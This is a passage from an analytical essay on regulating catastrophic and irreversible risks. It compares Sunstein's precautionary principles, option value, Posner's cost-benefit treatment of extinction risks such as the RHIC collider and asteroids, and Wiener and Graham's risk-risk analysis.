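Sunstein draws indirect support from research on how people decide to distribute goods and services. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found that most people reject both maximizing the average and Rawls's principle of allowing inequality only if it benefits the worst off. Instead, they prefer to maximize the average as long as nobody falls below a decent minimum. Sunstein suggests that a sensible society would treat precautions in much the same way, with a strong aversion to especially bad outcomes but no rule of always avoiding the worst. However, a catastrophe that killed everyone would put everyone below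 any minimum, so a society that insisted on protecting the minimum absolutely would again have to spend on all twenty possible catastrophes first. The comparison helps Sunstein only if society can make exceptions to the minimum when protecting it costs too much.

Sunstein's warning about "miracles" concerns lost benefits rather than spending. Someone who follows maximin ignores a possible miracle because it is a best case. He thinks prudent regulators should consider best cases as well.

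How much this limits the exception depends partly on how officials describe the choice. Suppose a new technology might kill 10 million people, or might cure a disease that will otherwise kill 10 million, and nobody knows how likely either is. If officials count the cure as a gain from allowing the technology, maximin favors a ban. If they count the deaths from the disease as an outcome of the ban, the ban's worst case is just as bad, and maximin no longer favors it. The second description is more accurate, because those people would die under the ban. But it works only for benefits that prevent a disaster. A ban on a technology that might make everyone ten times richer doesn't have a catastrophic worst case, so officials have to consider that benefit separately.

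### Whether this is still an exception

With these limits, Sunstein describes his approach as a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin. This raises again the problem he warned of in 2002, that a precautionary principle amended to count costs would come to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose a $10 billion precaution would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The precaution breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. If officials know the chance is between 1% and 5%, the precaution passes an ordinary cost-benefit test throughout that range, so they don't need an exception. If they know the chance is between 0.02% and 0.05%, the precaution fails the test throughout. Officials who followed maximin without qualification would still take the precaution, but Sunstein's point about infinite risk aversion under bounded uncertainty counts against doing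 so.

The exception matters when the range includes the breakeven probability, or when nobody can give a range. A cost-benefit analyst would use a best guess. If that guess is 0.01%, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the analyst would reject the precaution. Under Sunstein's test, officials who think the guess has no real support can set it aside. They can take the precaution because the catastrophe is a thousand times worse than the cost, provided they don't give up something enormous by doing so.

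So the exception remains distinct from cost-benefit analysis, though in fewer cases than the word "maximin" suggests. It also depends heavily on the claim that nobody knows the probability. If the analyst can give good reasons for the 0.01%, the situation is one of risk, and the precaution costs ten times the expected loss. Two officials who agree about the possible damage and the cost may therefore disagree about the precaution simply because only one of them trusts the estimate.

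### The ending of the 2024 essay

Despite these limits, Sunstein concludes that when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent, "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures". He includes artificial intelligence among his examples. He thinks such measures would give people some peace of mind, and his answer to the worry that a society might overdo them is "so be it". He also says that nobody can defend a simple rule for the hardest cases, and that officials have to make a judgment that decision theory can't supply. He half-jokingly calls his concluding paragraphs a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

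This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. In the many-hazards example, too many precautions leave a society in poverty and exposed to hazards that are almost certain to happen. A few sentences before the ending, Sunstein warns that efforts to eliminate risks may deprive us of a miracle. His 2002 argument against the strong precautionary principle also depended on the point that precautions can themselves kill people.

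One way to make the ending consistent is to apply it only when his three conditions hold. Excess precaution would then be tolerable because the losses couldn't be extreme. But the ending would then add very little, since he has already said that maximin makes most sense in those cases.

The ending makes better sense as advice for cases that the conditions don't settle, especially since it comes right after Sunstein's remark that the hardest cases have no simple rule. If officials have compared the worst cases and the losses and still can't decide, they may choose the precaution and accept that it might prove unnecessary. On this reading, the ending loosens the exception, because uncertainty about a catastrophe favors the precaution when the comparison has no clear result. The ending still doesn't help if the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe of unknown probability, because officials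 would then have the same reason to take strong measures against the precaution.

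## What irreversibility adds to catastrophe

Excessive precautions are easier to accept if a government can relax them once it learns that the danger was small, but the harm from taking too few may be permanent. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein therefore proposed a second rule alongside his catastrophe principle, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

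Keeping the option open may require spending money, accepting a delay or taking an inconvenient early measure. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as a premium for freezing the status quo while people gather new information. Whether the premium is justified depends on what "irreversible" means.

### Four meanings of the word

In one sense every act is irreversible, because time runs only one way. If an oil company delays drilling in Alaska for five years, nobody can go back and use the oil during those years, and the decision to drill can't be undone either. A principle that relied on this sense of irreversibility would count against every option, as the strong precautionary principle does.

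Environmentalists usually use "irreversible" in a narrower sense, to mean a large, lasting change for the worse. As Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, permanence is then largely a matter of how serious the harm is. Two hundred deaths are worse than two hundred illnesses, partly because sick people can recover. But permanence alone doesn't justify a special principle, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. An analyst who has already counted a loss as permanent shouldn't count it as larger still because it is irreversible.

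Sunstein thinks irreversibility matters in its own right in two other senses. A loss may close off later choices, which is his main concern with climate change, or it may destroy something irreplaceable, such as a species of tiger. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as a wild river, but people who valued the river for its origins and history would not accept it as a substitute.

Uniqueness doesn't make a thing infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect an endangered species, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others. Sunstein thinks that recognizing uniqueness helps people see why they can't dismiss certain losses as mere "costs", but he admits that uniqueness is hard to turn into a rule. Two officials could agree that the tiger is irreplaceable and still disagree by a billion dollars about what to spend on it. The closing off of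 choices is more useful for making rules, because economists can put a value on keeping a choice open.

### Paying to wait

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the classic account of this value. They imagined a government deciding whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cutting. If it keeps the forest, it can still allow logging later, but it can't undo clear-cutting. When the government doesn't yet know what the forest is worth, it should be willing to give up some benefit to wait and find out.

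In an invented example, a company has developed a grass that spreads by itself, so nobody could remove it once it grew wild. The grass would bring farmers $10 billion in its first ten years and $40 billion after that. It also has a 10% chance of ruining other crops, which would cost $300 billion, all of it after the first ten years. The government can allow the grass now, or wait ten years and spend $2 billion on research that will show whether the grass is harmful.

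If the government allows the grass now, the benefits are $50 billion and the expected loss is $30 billion, so the expected value is $20 billion. An analyst who compared this only with a permanent ban, which has a value of zero, would allow the grass.

If the government waits, it gives up the first $10 billion and pays for the research. It then has a 90% chance of learning that the grass is safe and collecting the remaining $40 billion. If the research finds a danger, it bans the grass. The expected value is $36 billion minus the $2 billion research cost, or $34 billion, so waiting is better by $14 billion.

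The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Allow now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove the grass; research settles the question | $20 billion | $34 billion |
| Nobody can remove the grass; research settles nothing | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| The government can remove the grass; research settles the question | $44 billion | $34 billion |

In the last row, the government allows the grass while the research goes on and removes it if the results are bad. The possible harm and its probability are the same as in the first row, but going ahead is now better. In the second row, waiting only means allowing the same dangerous grass ten years later. The case for waiting therefore depends on learning as well as irreversibility, a condition the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis also stresses.

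Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, splits the value of waiting into two parts. In the first row, $10 billion comes from being able to allow the grass later, even if nobody learns anything. The other $24 billion, after subtracting the cost of the research, comes from learning, and economists call it the quasi-option value. A government should go ahead now only if doing so, compared with never doing it, is worth more than both parts together. Here, going ahead now is worth $20 billion and waiting is worth $34 billion.

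Counting option value doesn't require any aversion to risk. Unlike the catastrophe premium, option value is already part of the expected value of waiting, so an analyst who leaves it out has made a mistake by the ordinary standards of cost-benefit analysis. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle resembles the mildest form of Sunstein's catastrophe principle in this way, since both require officials to count something they might otherwise miss.

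Sunstein intends the principle for cases where regulators don't know the probability of harm, which means they can't calculate the option value. They can still look for a breakeven point. In the example, waiting is better than allowing the grass now if the chance of harm is above about 4.6%. An analyst who considered only allowing it now or banning it forever would allow it if the chance were below about 16.7%. So if regulators know only that the chance is between 5% and 15%, they know enough to wait. If they can't give even a range, the research might still be worthwhile because it could reveal the probability, but nobody could say how much to pay for it. Sunstein says only that the right premium "depends on the details".

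There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. The OECD's guide describes an early study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Two grounds for precaution

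Sunstein doesn't require a catastrophe to be irreversible. The abstract of his 2006 article describes risks that are "potentially irreversible or catastrophic" and gives each kind its own principle, although the title joins the two words with "and". If a rare frog died out without harming anyone, the loss would be irreversible but not catastrophic. A flu pandemic that killed 500,000 people would be a catastrophe by his threshold, even if the country recovered within a few years.

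If the pandemic counted as irreversible because its deaths are permanent, so would every other disaster that killed anyone, and a requirement of irreversibility would exclude none of them. The requirement makes a difference only if it means that society can't recover or change course. This matters for Goklany and Thierer, who, unlike Sunstein, make irreversibility a condition of their exceptions.

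The two principles combine for hazards that are both irreversible and catastrophic. Under the combined principle, a government takes special precautions against the worst case and also pays to keep its ability to prevent that case later. For example, it might restrict a dangerous activity while funding research and preparing a permanent ban in case the research shows one is needed.

The two parts differ in how long they last. An option is meant to be temporary, and the government lets it lapse if the research finds no danger. Maximin justifies the precaution for as long as nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe, even after fifty years of inconclusive research. By then the argument from option value would be very weak, because there would be little reason to expect to learn more by waiting another year.

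### When the precaution is irreversible too

So far the precaution has been a delay, which the government can end when it likes. But many precautions require spending that nobody can recover, which economists call a sunk cost. Sunk costs can turn the argument for early action into an argument for delay.

Suppose factories are releasing a chemical that has a 10% chance of causing $300 billion of damage. The government can make them install equipment that costs $25 billion and has no other use. The expected loss is $30 billion, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose ten years of research, at negligible cost, would show whether the chemical is harmful. If the equipment would work just as well after the wait, the government should wait, because there is a 90% chance that the factories will never need it. Waiting reduces the expected cost from $25 billion to $2.5 billion.

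Waiting is still better if half of the damage would be unavoidable by then. The government would have a 10% chance of paying $25 billion for the equipment and suffering $150 billion of damage, for an expected cost of $17.5 billion. It should act at once only if waiting would make more than three quarters of the damage unavoidable.

Members of the public may reason in a similar way. The OECD's guide reports a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. It tested whether they would pay less for an immediate improvement because it meant losing the chance to learn more about its value first. The researchers put the cost of giving up that chance at more than 75% of what people would pay on average. The sample was small, but the result illustrates that option value can count against environmental protection as well as for it.

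Posner has used options to defend early action on climate change, arguing that modest cuts in emissions now would make it cheaper to slow or stop warming later, because greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and are practically impossible to remove. Sunstein agrees that this is important but thinks Posner leaves out the irreversible effects of cutting emissions. He says the problem usually involves "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting emissions requires capital spending that nobody can recover, and some economists have concluded that uncertainty is a reason to invest less for now. Sunstein adds that a country that gives up fossil fuels may rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own.

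He answers the sunk-cost objection by comparing the likelihood and size of the irreversible losses on each side. Waiting makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime, and he believes the permanent losses from climate change are large enough to justify sinking money into emission cuts. He admits that future generations will probably be richer and know more, and that heavy spending now could leave them less money to deal with the damage. But waiting could also leave them fewer ways to respond.

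This answers the objection for climate change, if Sunstein is right about the losses, but the objection still holds wherever delay would do little harm. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle therefore doesn't always favor regulation, and a company facing an expensive new rule could reasonably appeal to it too.

A choice that looks reversible may also be hard to reverse in practice. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, made this point in a 1989 case about a law that requires officials to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He argued that officials are much less likely to abandon a project once it is nearly complete, whatever a late study finds. Similarly, even if the government were technically able to remove the grass, it might lack the political will after ten years, when thousands of farmers might depend on it.

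### When the two principles conflict

The option principle favors keeping choices open, but preventing a catastrophe sometimes requires closing one. Suppose a bat species carries a virus that might start a deadly pandemic, and nobody can say how likely that is. A government could remove the danger by exterminating the bats. The catastrophe principle would favor doing so if the losses were tolerable. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle would favor keeping the bats away from people while scientists studied the virus, because the government could still exterminate them later but could never bring them back.

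Neither principle settles which should give way. Sunstein's method of comparing the losses on each side suggests that the catastrophe principle should usually prevail, since hundreds of thousands of human lives matter more than a species of bat. But if keeping the bats away from people would remove nearly all the danger, exterminating them would add little safety and cause a permanent loss.

Flexibility can also be dangerous. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Regulators who expect to give in to lobbying or short-term thinking may likewise want to bind themselves. Governments that make a treaty very hard to leave give up option value for this reason. This makes sense if later officials are likely to be weak, but not if they are likely to be better informed.

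### Extinction as the limiting case

Human extinction is irreversible in every sense. Nothing could replace humanity, and nobody would be left to make another choice.

Irreversibility also removes the chance to learn from a mistake. If a technology killed 200 million people, the survivors could ban it and protect everyone born afterwards, though that wouldn't make the deaths acceptable. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to act on the discovery that it was dangerous. Governments manage most hazards partly by trial and error, tightening the rules after accidents, but they would have to learn how to prevent extinction before any such accident happened.

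This strengthens the case for waiting if people can study the danger safely, for instance through small trials or laboratory work. It strengthens the case much less if the only way to find out whether a technology is fatal is to use it. Waiting would then give people some extra years before they took the same risk, but they would go without the technology's benefits during those years.

Even the irreversibility of extinction doesn't justify unlimited spending. Sunstein's point that a unique thing need not be infinitely valuable applies to humanity too, or a society would have to give up everything else to remove the faintest chance of extinction. A precaution against one cause of extinction might also make another more likely, for example if a government permanently banned a technology that could one day deflect an asteroid. Both extinctions would be equally irreversible, so the government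 would have to judge which was more probable. A temporary ban would at least let it reconsider if an asteroid were detected early enough.

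## Posner's cost-benefit test for threats to human survival

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner adapts cost-benefit analysis to dangers on this scale, even when the possible loss is the whole human race and the probability is little more than a guess. Sunstein turns to maximin instead, because officials can't calculate an expected loss. Posner also made his argument in lectures, articles, and a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

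### Which dangers count

The Center for Effective Government, an American policy group, describes Posner's catastrophes as events that pose "a small but plausible risk of extinction" for humanity. He also included threats to very large parts of the world's population, according to RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), a summary of a lecture he gave at a Washington research institute.

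Posner concentrates on four dangers: a large asteroid, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism. He leaves out natural pandemics because germs that kill their hosts quickly tend not to spread, and he treats superintelligent robots as a problem for later generations. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a critical review of the book, points out that even these four differ enormously. Posner's worst case for the climate is a permanent 20% loss of output, while the accelerator accident would destroy the Earth.

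In another review, *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone (2005) asks why an event that killed a quarter of humanity should not count as a catastrophe. The answer makes little difference to Posner's method, because he applies it to smaller disasters too. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he imagines that a tsunami like the one of December 2004 strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people, or 2,500 a year on average. A warning system is worth having if it costs less each year than the losses it prevents, but moving everyone away from the coast usually costs more than it saves. This tsunami would meet Sunstein's threshold of hundreds of thousands of deaths but not Posner's. Sunstein uses the number of deaths to help decide which rule to apply, whereas Posner uses it only to calculate the size of the loss.

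### The price of extinction

To calculate an expected loss, Posner needs a dollar value for human extinction. For ordinary risks he uses $7 million per life, which comes from the same kind of evidence as Sunstein's $6 million. At that rate, the deaths of six billion people would cost $42 quadrillion.

Posner uses a much lower figure, $50,000 per life, when the chance of death is below about one in a million. He then doubles the number of lives to 12 billion, as a crude allowance for people who would never be born, which puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion.

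Posner gives several reasons for the reduction. The studies behind the $7 million come mostly from rich countries and cover risks far larger than the chance of extinction. He also thinks people will accept a very small risk for a negligible benefit. He suggests that the compensation people want may not be proportional to the risk when the risk is tiny, just as it isn't when the risk is very large. Someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for $7,000 would want far more than 167 times as much to play Russian roulette, although the chance of death is only 167 times greater.

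Parson finds none of this persuasive. Researchers can't observe how people price such tiny risks, because even at $5 million a life the sums would be a few dollars or less. That lack of data doesn't support a lower value per life. People do ignore some small risks, but they overestimate others that are unfamiliar or dreaded, and extinction is surely both. In standard economic models, the value of a life stays constant for any risk below about 1 in 1,000.

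The reduction also has the strange result that, by Posner's figures, killing a quarter of humanity is five times as costly as killing everyone. He considers an asteroid about two kilometers wide that would kill 1.5 billion people. Its annual probability is about 1 in 250,000, which is above his cutoff, so he values each life at $2 million and puts the loss at $3 quadrillion.

Posner's best defense is that he offers $600 trillion as an extremely conservative estimate of the cost of extinction. If a project fails a cost-benefit test even when the analyst undervalues extinction, a more realistic value would strengthen the case against it.

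### The collider calculation

Posner's main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator that began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Before it started, some people worried that colliding gold nuclei might produce a "strangelet", a compact lump of unusual matter. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might convert the matter around it into more of itself until the Earth shrank to a sphere about 100 meters across.

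The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. Kapusta (2008) explains in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that the physicists expected any strangelet to have a positive charge, so ordinary nuclei would repel it. They also noted that energetic cosmic rays had struck the moon for billions of years without destroying it. They concluded that the risk was slight, but they didn't compare it with the benefits of the experiments.

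Posner makes that comparison using the collider's construction and operating costs, a guess that its research is worth $250 million a year, and an assumed 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. Stone gives the book's totals, which assume the collider runs for ten years and discount future amounts at 3% a year.

| Item | Amount per year | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Paid once | $600 million |
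| Operation | $130 million | $1.1 billion |
| Benefits | $250 million | $2.1 billion |
| **Net benefit, ignoring extinction** | | **$400 million** |
| Expected cost of extinction ($600 trillion × 1 in 10 million) | $60 million | $500 million |
| **Net benefit, counting extinction** | | **−$100 million** |

The danger turns a gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million, so the collider fails the test.

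Even so, Posner's reduced value of life makes this calculation much less cautious than the mildest form of Sunstein's principle. A 1 in 10 million annual chance of six billion deaths is an expected 600 deaths a year. At Sunstein's $6 million a life, that is $3.6 billion a year, sixty times Posner's $60 million, even without counting future people.

### What drives the result

The next table varies only the annual probability in Posner's calculation. It uses unrounded present values, so his result appears as −$90 million.

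| Annual probability of disaster | Present value of expected extinction cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | $420 million |
| 1 in 500 million | $10 million | $410 million |
| 1 in 12 million | $420 million | About zero |
| 1 in 10 million | $510 million | −$90 million |
| 1 in 5 million | $1 billion | −$600 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | $10.2 billion | −$9.8 billion |

The collider breaks even at a disaster risk of about 1 in 12 million, so at Posner's assumed risk of 1 in 10 million, its costs slightly exceed its benefits. Posner says his number is a guess. It lies between the results of two groups of physicists. Arnon Dar and his colleagues put the chance at no more than 1 in 50 million over the collider's life, or about 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven reviewers offered several upper bounds, including one of 1 in 500,000. Posner takes this as a figure for ten years, which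 gives 1 in 5 million a year, while Parson takes it as a figure for a single year, which would make the annual bound ten times higher.

Both groups gave upper bounds, not estimates. An upper bound is the largest probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, and the real probability may be far smaller or zero. Kapusta illustrates the difference with a lottery. If a lottery sells five million tickets, someone will eventually win, but a bound of 1 in 5 million on a strangelet disaster doesn't mean that the collider would eventually destroy the Earth if it ran long enough, because the laws of physics may make the disaster impossible. An article in the magazine Reason criticized Posner for quoting the 1 in 500,000 figure in a talk without mentioning later calculations that put the chance far lower.

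Posner's choice of probability weakens his claim that he has biased the analysis in the collider's favor. His value for extinction may be far too low, which would favor the collider, but his probability is fifty times Dar's upper bound, which counts against it. Nobody can tell from the total which choice has the larger effect.

Experience should also change the estimated probability. Posner argued in 2004 that four years of safe operation hadn't disproved such a small chance of disaster. That is true, but Stone replies that those years should still have lowered the estimate. The reduction would be small if the danger came from a rare event that was equally unlikely in every collision, but larger if the doubt was about whether such collisions readily produce dangerous strangelets, because then a disaster would probably have happened early on.

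Changing the estimated benefits can also reverse the result. Posner calls his figure of $250 million a "wild guess", and raising it to just over $260 million would make the collider pass the test. Lowering it to $200 million would make the collider fail even if it posed no danger. Posner thinks the true figure is probably lower than his estimate, because the experiments mainly satisfy physicists' curiosity about the early universe, and he doubts that taxpayers should pay for that. If he is right, the case against the collider depends very little on the risk of a strangelet disaster.

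The dollar value placed on extinction matters even more. Parson says that a conventional value of life would raise it by 40 to 100 times. The breakeven probability would then fall to between 1 in 480 million and 1 in 1.2 billion, so a danger at Dar's upper bound could be enough to stop the project. The physicist Adrian Kent estimated that 100 quadrillion people might live before the sun destroys the Earth. If each of those lives were valued at $50,000 without discounting, the collider would fail the cost-benefit test at any annual probability of catastrophe above about 1 in 100 trillion.

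Another limitation is that the calculation weighs against building such a collider but doesn't justify closing one that already exists. Stone reads it as a case for closing RHIC, at least temporarily, but by 2004 the $600 million for construction was a sunk cost. By Posner's own figures, another year of operation would bring benefits of $250 million, against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected extinction cost. That is a net benefit of $60 million a year, so closing the collider would make sense only if the annual chance of disaster were above 1 in 5 million.

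Posner's complaint about how the laboratory reached its decision doesn't depend on these numbers. He thought the reviewers had a professional interest in letting the experiments go ahead, and he wanted Congress to consider a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Kapusta, a physicist, thinks the review was fair because physicists enjoy proving each other wrong. But he considers Posner's perspective legitimate and sees some sense in having teams argue for and against an experiment.

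### A modest version of the precautionary principle

Posner first uses expected value, assigning a low monetary value to human extinction. He then departs from expected value by proposing what he calls a modest version of the precautionary principle. Parson describes this as a suggested bias in estimating costs and benefits rather than a separate method of analysis.

Posner starts from evidence that extra wealth does little for people who are already rich. Happiness is only weakly associated with wealth, and rich people spend much of their additional income on goods whose value lies in having more than their neighbors. People are also reluctant to gamble with years of healthy life. Posner concludes that more consumption in rich countries is unlikely to make up for a higher risk of catastrophe.

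Suppose a new technology would give people in a rich country an extra $100 billion of consumption but add $60 billion to the expected loss from catastrophe. The technology passes an expected-value test, with a net benefit of $40 billion. If the extra consumption improves people's lives only half as much as the dollar figure implies, an official following Posner's principle would count it as $50 billion and reject the technology.

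Counting the gain at half its value has the same effect here as doubling the loss, but the principle differs from Sunstein's catastrophe premium because it depends on how much the people who benefit need the gain. If the technology were a cheap vaccine, or a crop for farmers close to starvation, Posner's reason for discounting the gain would disappear, while a premium on the loss would still apply.

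The principle also means that a rich country loses less welfare by paying for precautions, since the money comes out of consumption that does little good. Rawls attached a condition to maximin, that the chooser cares little about further gains, and Sunstein found it implausible for climate policy. The principle gives that condition some support, but only for people who are already well off. Posner also differs from maximin in comparing gains with losses instead of looking only at the worst case.

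Whether Posner's principle is really an exception depends on how officials measure benefits. It differs from expected value in dollars, but it would add nothing if an analyst measured people's welfare directly, because that analyst would already give less weight to a rich person's extra dollar. The principle is also vague. Posner criticizes the usual precautionary principle as "too squishy", and Parson thinks Posner's replacement is barely less squishy, because Posner doesn't say how large the discount should be or when he is applying it.

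### Working back from spending to probability

Posner accepts that officials often have no usable probability for a disaster. One of his responses is inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides what a government already spends to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. A government that spends $1 billion a year to prevent a $100 billion disaster is acting as if the annual chance of disaster were 1%.

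In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner applies this to bioterrorism, which the US government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent. He supposes that the worst reasonably possible attack would kill 100 million Americans, a loss of $700 trillion at $7 million a life. He raises this to $1 quadrillion to allow for the further damage from losing a third of the population. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner doesn't claim to know the true probability of such an attack in the coming year, but this figure seems too low to him, which suggests that the government may be spending too little.

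With Posner's method, officials no longer need to name a probability, but they still need to judge whether it is above or below 1 in 500,000. Sunstein's breakeven analysis also gives the probability that would justify a measure, but it starts from the cost of a proposed precaution, while Posner's method starts from current spending.

Inverse cost-benefit analysis can also mislead, because a large expected loss doesn't mean that more spending would be worthwhile. In Posner's example, a disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, and the first $1 billion spent on prevention reduces this to $500 million. Spending another $1 billion to remove the rest would be a waste. With bioterrorism, more spending might even increase the danger, because every new scientist or guard in a laboratory with deadly germs is one more person who could steal them. For these reasons he calls the result only a clue.

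Parson works out when Posner's formula is exact. If each 1% increase in spending reduces the probability of disaster by *a*%, the best level of spending is *a* × P × L, where P is the probability that remains at that level and L is the loss. Posner's formula leaves out *a*, so it gives the right answer only when *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.1, which means that doubling the budget cuts the probability by only about 7%, the government should spend a tenth of the expected loss. If no precaution works at all, it should spend nothing, however large the loss.

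### Looking for a tolerable window

When officials lack the information to find the best amount to spend, they can use the tolerable-windows approach to look for a range of acceptable spending instead. Stone explains that they may still know enough about costs and benefits to avoid spending far too little or far too much.

In an invented example, a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and officials know only that its annual probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is therefore between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The officials can choose among four annual budgets, with larger budgets removing more of the danger.

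| Annual budget | Danger removed | Extra cost over the budget above | Extra benefit at 1 in 10,000 | Extra benefit at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | $100 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| $300 million | 80% | $200 million | $300 million | $3 billion |
| $800 million | 90% | $500 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $2.8 billion | 95% | $2 billion | $50 million | $500 million |

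The increase to $300 million is worthwhile even at the lower probability, and the increase to $2.8 billion isn't worthwhile even at the higher one, so the window runs from $300 million to $800 million. The choice within it depends on a probability that nobody knows. At both ends, total benefits exceed total costs even if the probability is as low as 1 in 10,000.

This method avoids the main weakness of inverse cost-benefit analysis because officials look at what each increase in spending achieves. But they need much more information, since they have to know the range of probabilities and how well each precaution works. The method therefore suits bounded uncertainty better than Knightian uncertainty. If the probability could be anything from zero to one, the window would usually be too wide to help.

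Posner applied the approach to RHIC-II, a planned upgrade that would increase the collider's capacity to produce collisions up to fortyfold. He concluded that the laboratory should postpone the upgrade while physicists studied the danger further. This is a judgment about time more than money. Like the case for option value, it depends on whether physicists could learn anything important without running the upgraded machine.

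### Parson's criticism

Parson agrees with Posner that all four dangers deserve more attention than they were getting, but objects that Posner didn't reach this conclusion through a general method. He thinks Posner relies on separate arguments for each danger, applies his framework unevenly, and abandons it when it stops helping.

Parson finds the argument about asteroids the most convincing. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of different sizes strike, and the response is mostly public spending. The two-kilometer asteroid has an expected cost of $12 billion a year, while NASA was spending about $4 million a year on tracking dangerous objects. But the result depends on which asteroid Posner considers. For a ten-kilometer asteroid that would kill everyone, Posner's formula and his $600 trillion figure imply a probability of about 1 in 150 million. That is not far from astronomers'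 estimates, so the same spending looks roughly adequate. The case for spending more is therefore clearest for the two-kilometer asteroid, which would kill a quarter of humanity.

For the collider, Parson thinks the numbers are so easy to change that people will choose them to justify a decision they have already made. Inverse cost-benefit analysis is of little use here, because the government was spending almost nothing to prevent the accident, and the obvious way to prevent it is to stop or restrict the research. Parson sees this as a choice between restraint and the pursuit of knowledge, which a guess about material benefits doesn't capture.

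Posner's climate calculation, which compares US spending of about $2 billion with a loss of $67 trillion, needs correcting. When Parson adds spending on energy technology and assumes that the disaster would come some decades later, the implied probability of disaster becomes about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is within the range he considers realistic, so the method no longer clearly shows that the government is spending too little. Posner's proposal, a tax on emissions, rests on a separate argument that the tax would push companies to invent cleaner technology.

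Parson thinks it fairly clear that governments should do more about bioterrorism, but many of the possible measures restrict scientific research or civil liberties. Posner defends some restrictions without putting a price on the lost freedom. The sociologist Kieran Healy noticed a similar change in Posner's approach to terrorism. In *Posner forgets himself again* (2005), Healy accused him of abandoning cost-benefit methods after an online discussion in which Posner seemed to say that radical uncertainty rules out calculating with probabilities.

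Other economists have struggled to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophe. Weitzman (2009), who calls Parson's review insightful, says economists have yet to face the full implications of disasters with tiny and highly uncertain probabilities.

### What Posner's text can answer

In his 2008 chapter, Posner answers part of the criticism about spending by separating the total expected loss from the benefit of spending more. He also explains why a government might limit spending for now even when the danger is large. Emergency programs are expensive because they must pull workers and equipment away from other projects, and officials may later know more about the danger and the remedies.

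Posner's case is also stronger because the expected loss from asteroids was about 3,000 times what NASA was spending on the danger. By Parson's formula, that budget would have been right only if doubling it reduced the danger by about 0.02%. Officials can doubt that without a precise estimate of what extra spending would achieve. By 2017 spending had risen to $50 million a year, but Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, still thought it much too low against an expected cost of $12 billion. He pointed to a space telescope, costing $500 million to $750 million, that would pay for itself if it removed about 6% of a single year's expected loss. However, finding an asteroid saves lives only if people can then deflect it or move out of its way.

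Posner also has a reply to Parson's complaint that he avoids the problem of comparing present costs with future harms. In the chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he argues that abrupt warming could happen at any time, so officials can treat it as a present danger without choosing a discount rate. For more distant harms, he suggests thinking of a discount rate as a time horizon. Discounting a permanent yearly cost at 4% gives the same total as counting it in full for 25 years and then ignoring it, while a rate of 1% corresponds to 100 years. This makes the moral choice easier to see but doesn't settle which horizon is right. He also says there that nobody can assign any probability, high or low, to abrupt warming, so even without the discount rate, his formula lacks a probability to multiply the loss by.

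Posner does less to answer the criticism about values. He admits that a higher estimate of the collider's benefits could easily reverse his conclusion, which concedes Parson's point that the calculation can't settle the dispute. On bioterrorism, he suggests stockpiling vaccines that work against many diseases. This costs money but doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and his method can help officials decide how much to buy. He also suggests international controls on biological research and limits on publishing "recipes" for weapons. To judge those, officials would have to decide how much scientific freedom is worth, and he gives no figure for it.

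## Wiener and Graham on precaution weighed against the risks it creates

Posner's worry about theft by laboratory staff is an example of how a precaution can create a new danger. Jonathan Wiener and John Graham had already developed a method for such cases in their book *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They distinguish the target risk, which a government wants to reduce, from the countervailing risks that its measure creates.

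Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option because every option carries risks. Wiener and Graham respond to the same problem by comparing the risks. This comparison works for catastrophes as well as ordinary hazards, so Wiener and Graham can support strong measures against catastrophe without changing their method.

### How risk-risk analysis works

Officials start by listing the target risk and the countervailing risks of each measure. They estimate how much of the target risk each measure would remove and how much new risk it would add. Then they look for another measure that would lower both kinds of risk, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior move".

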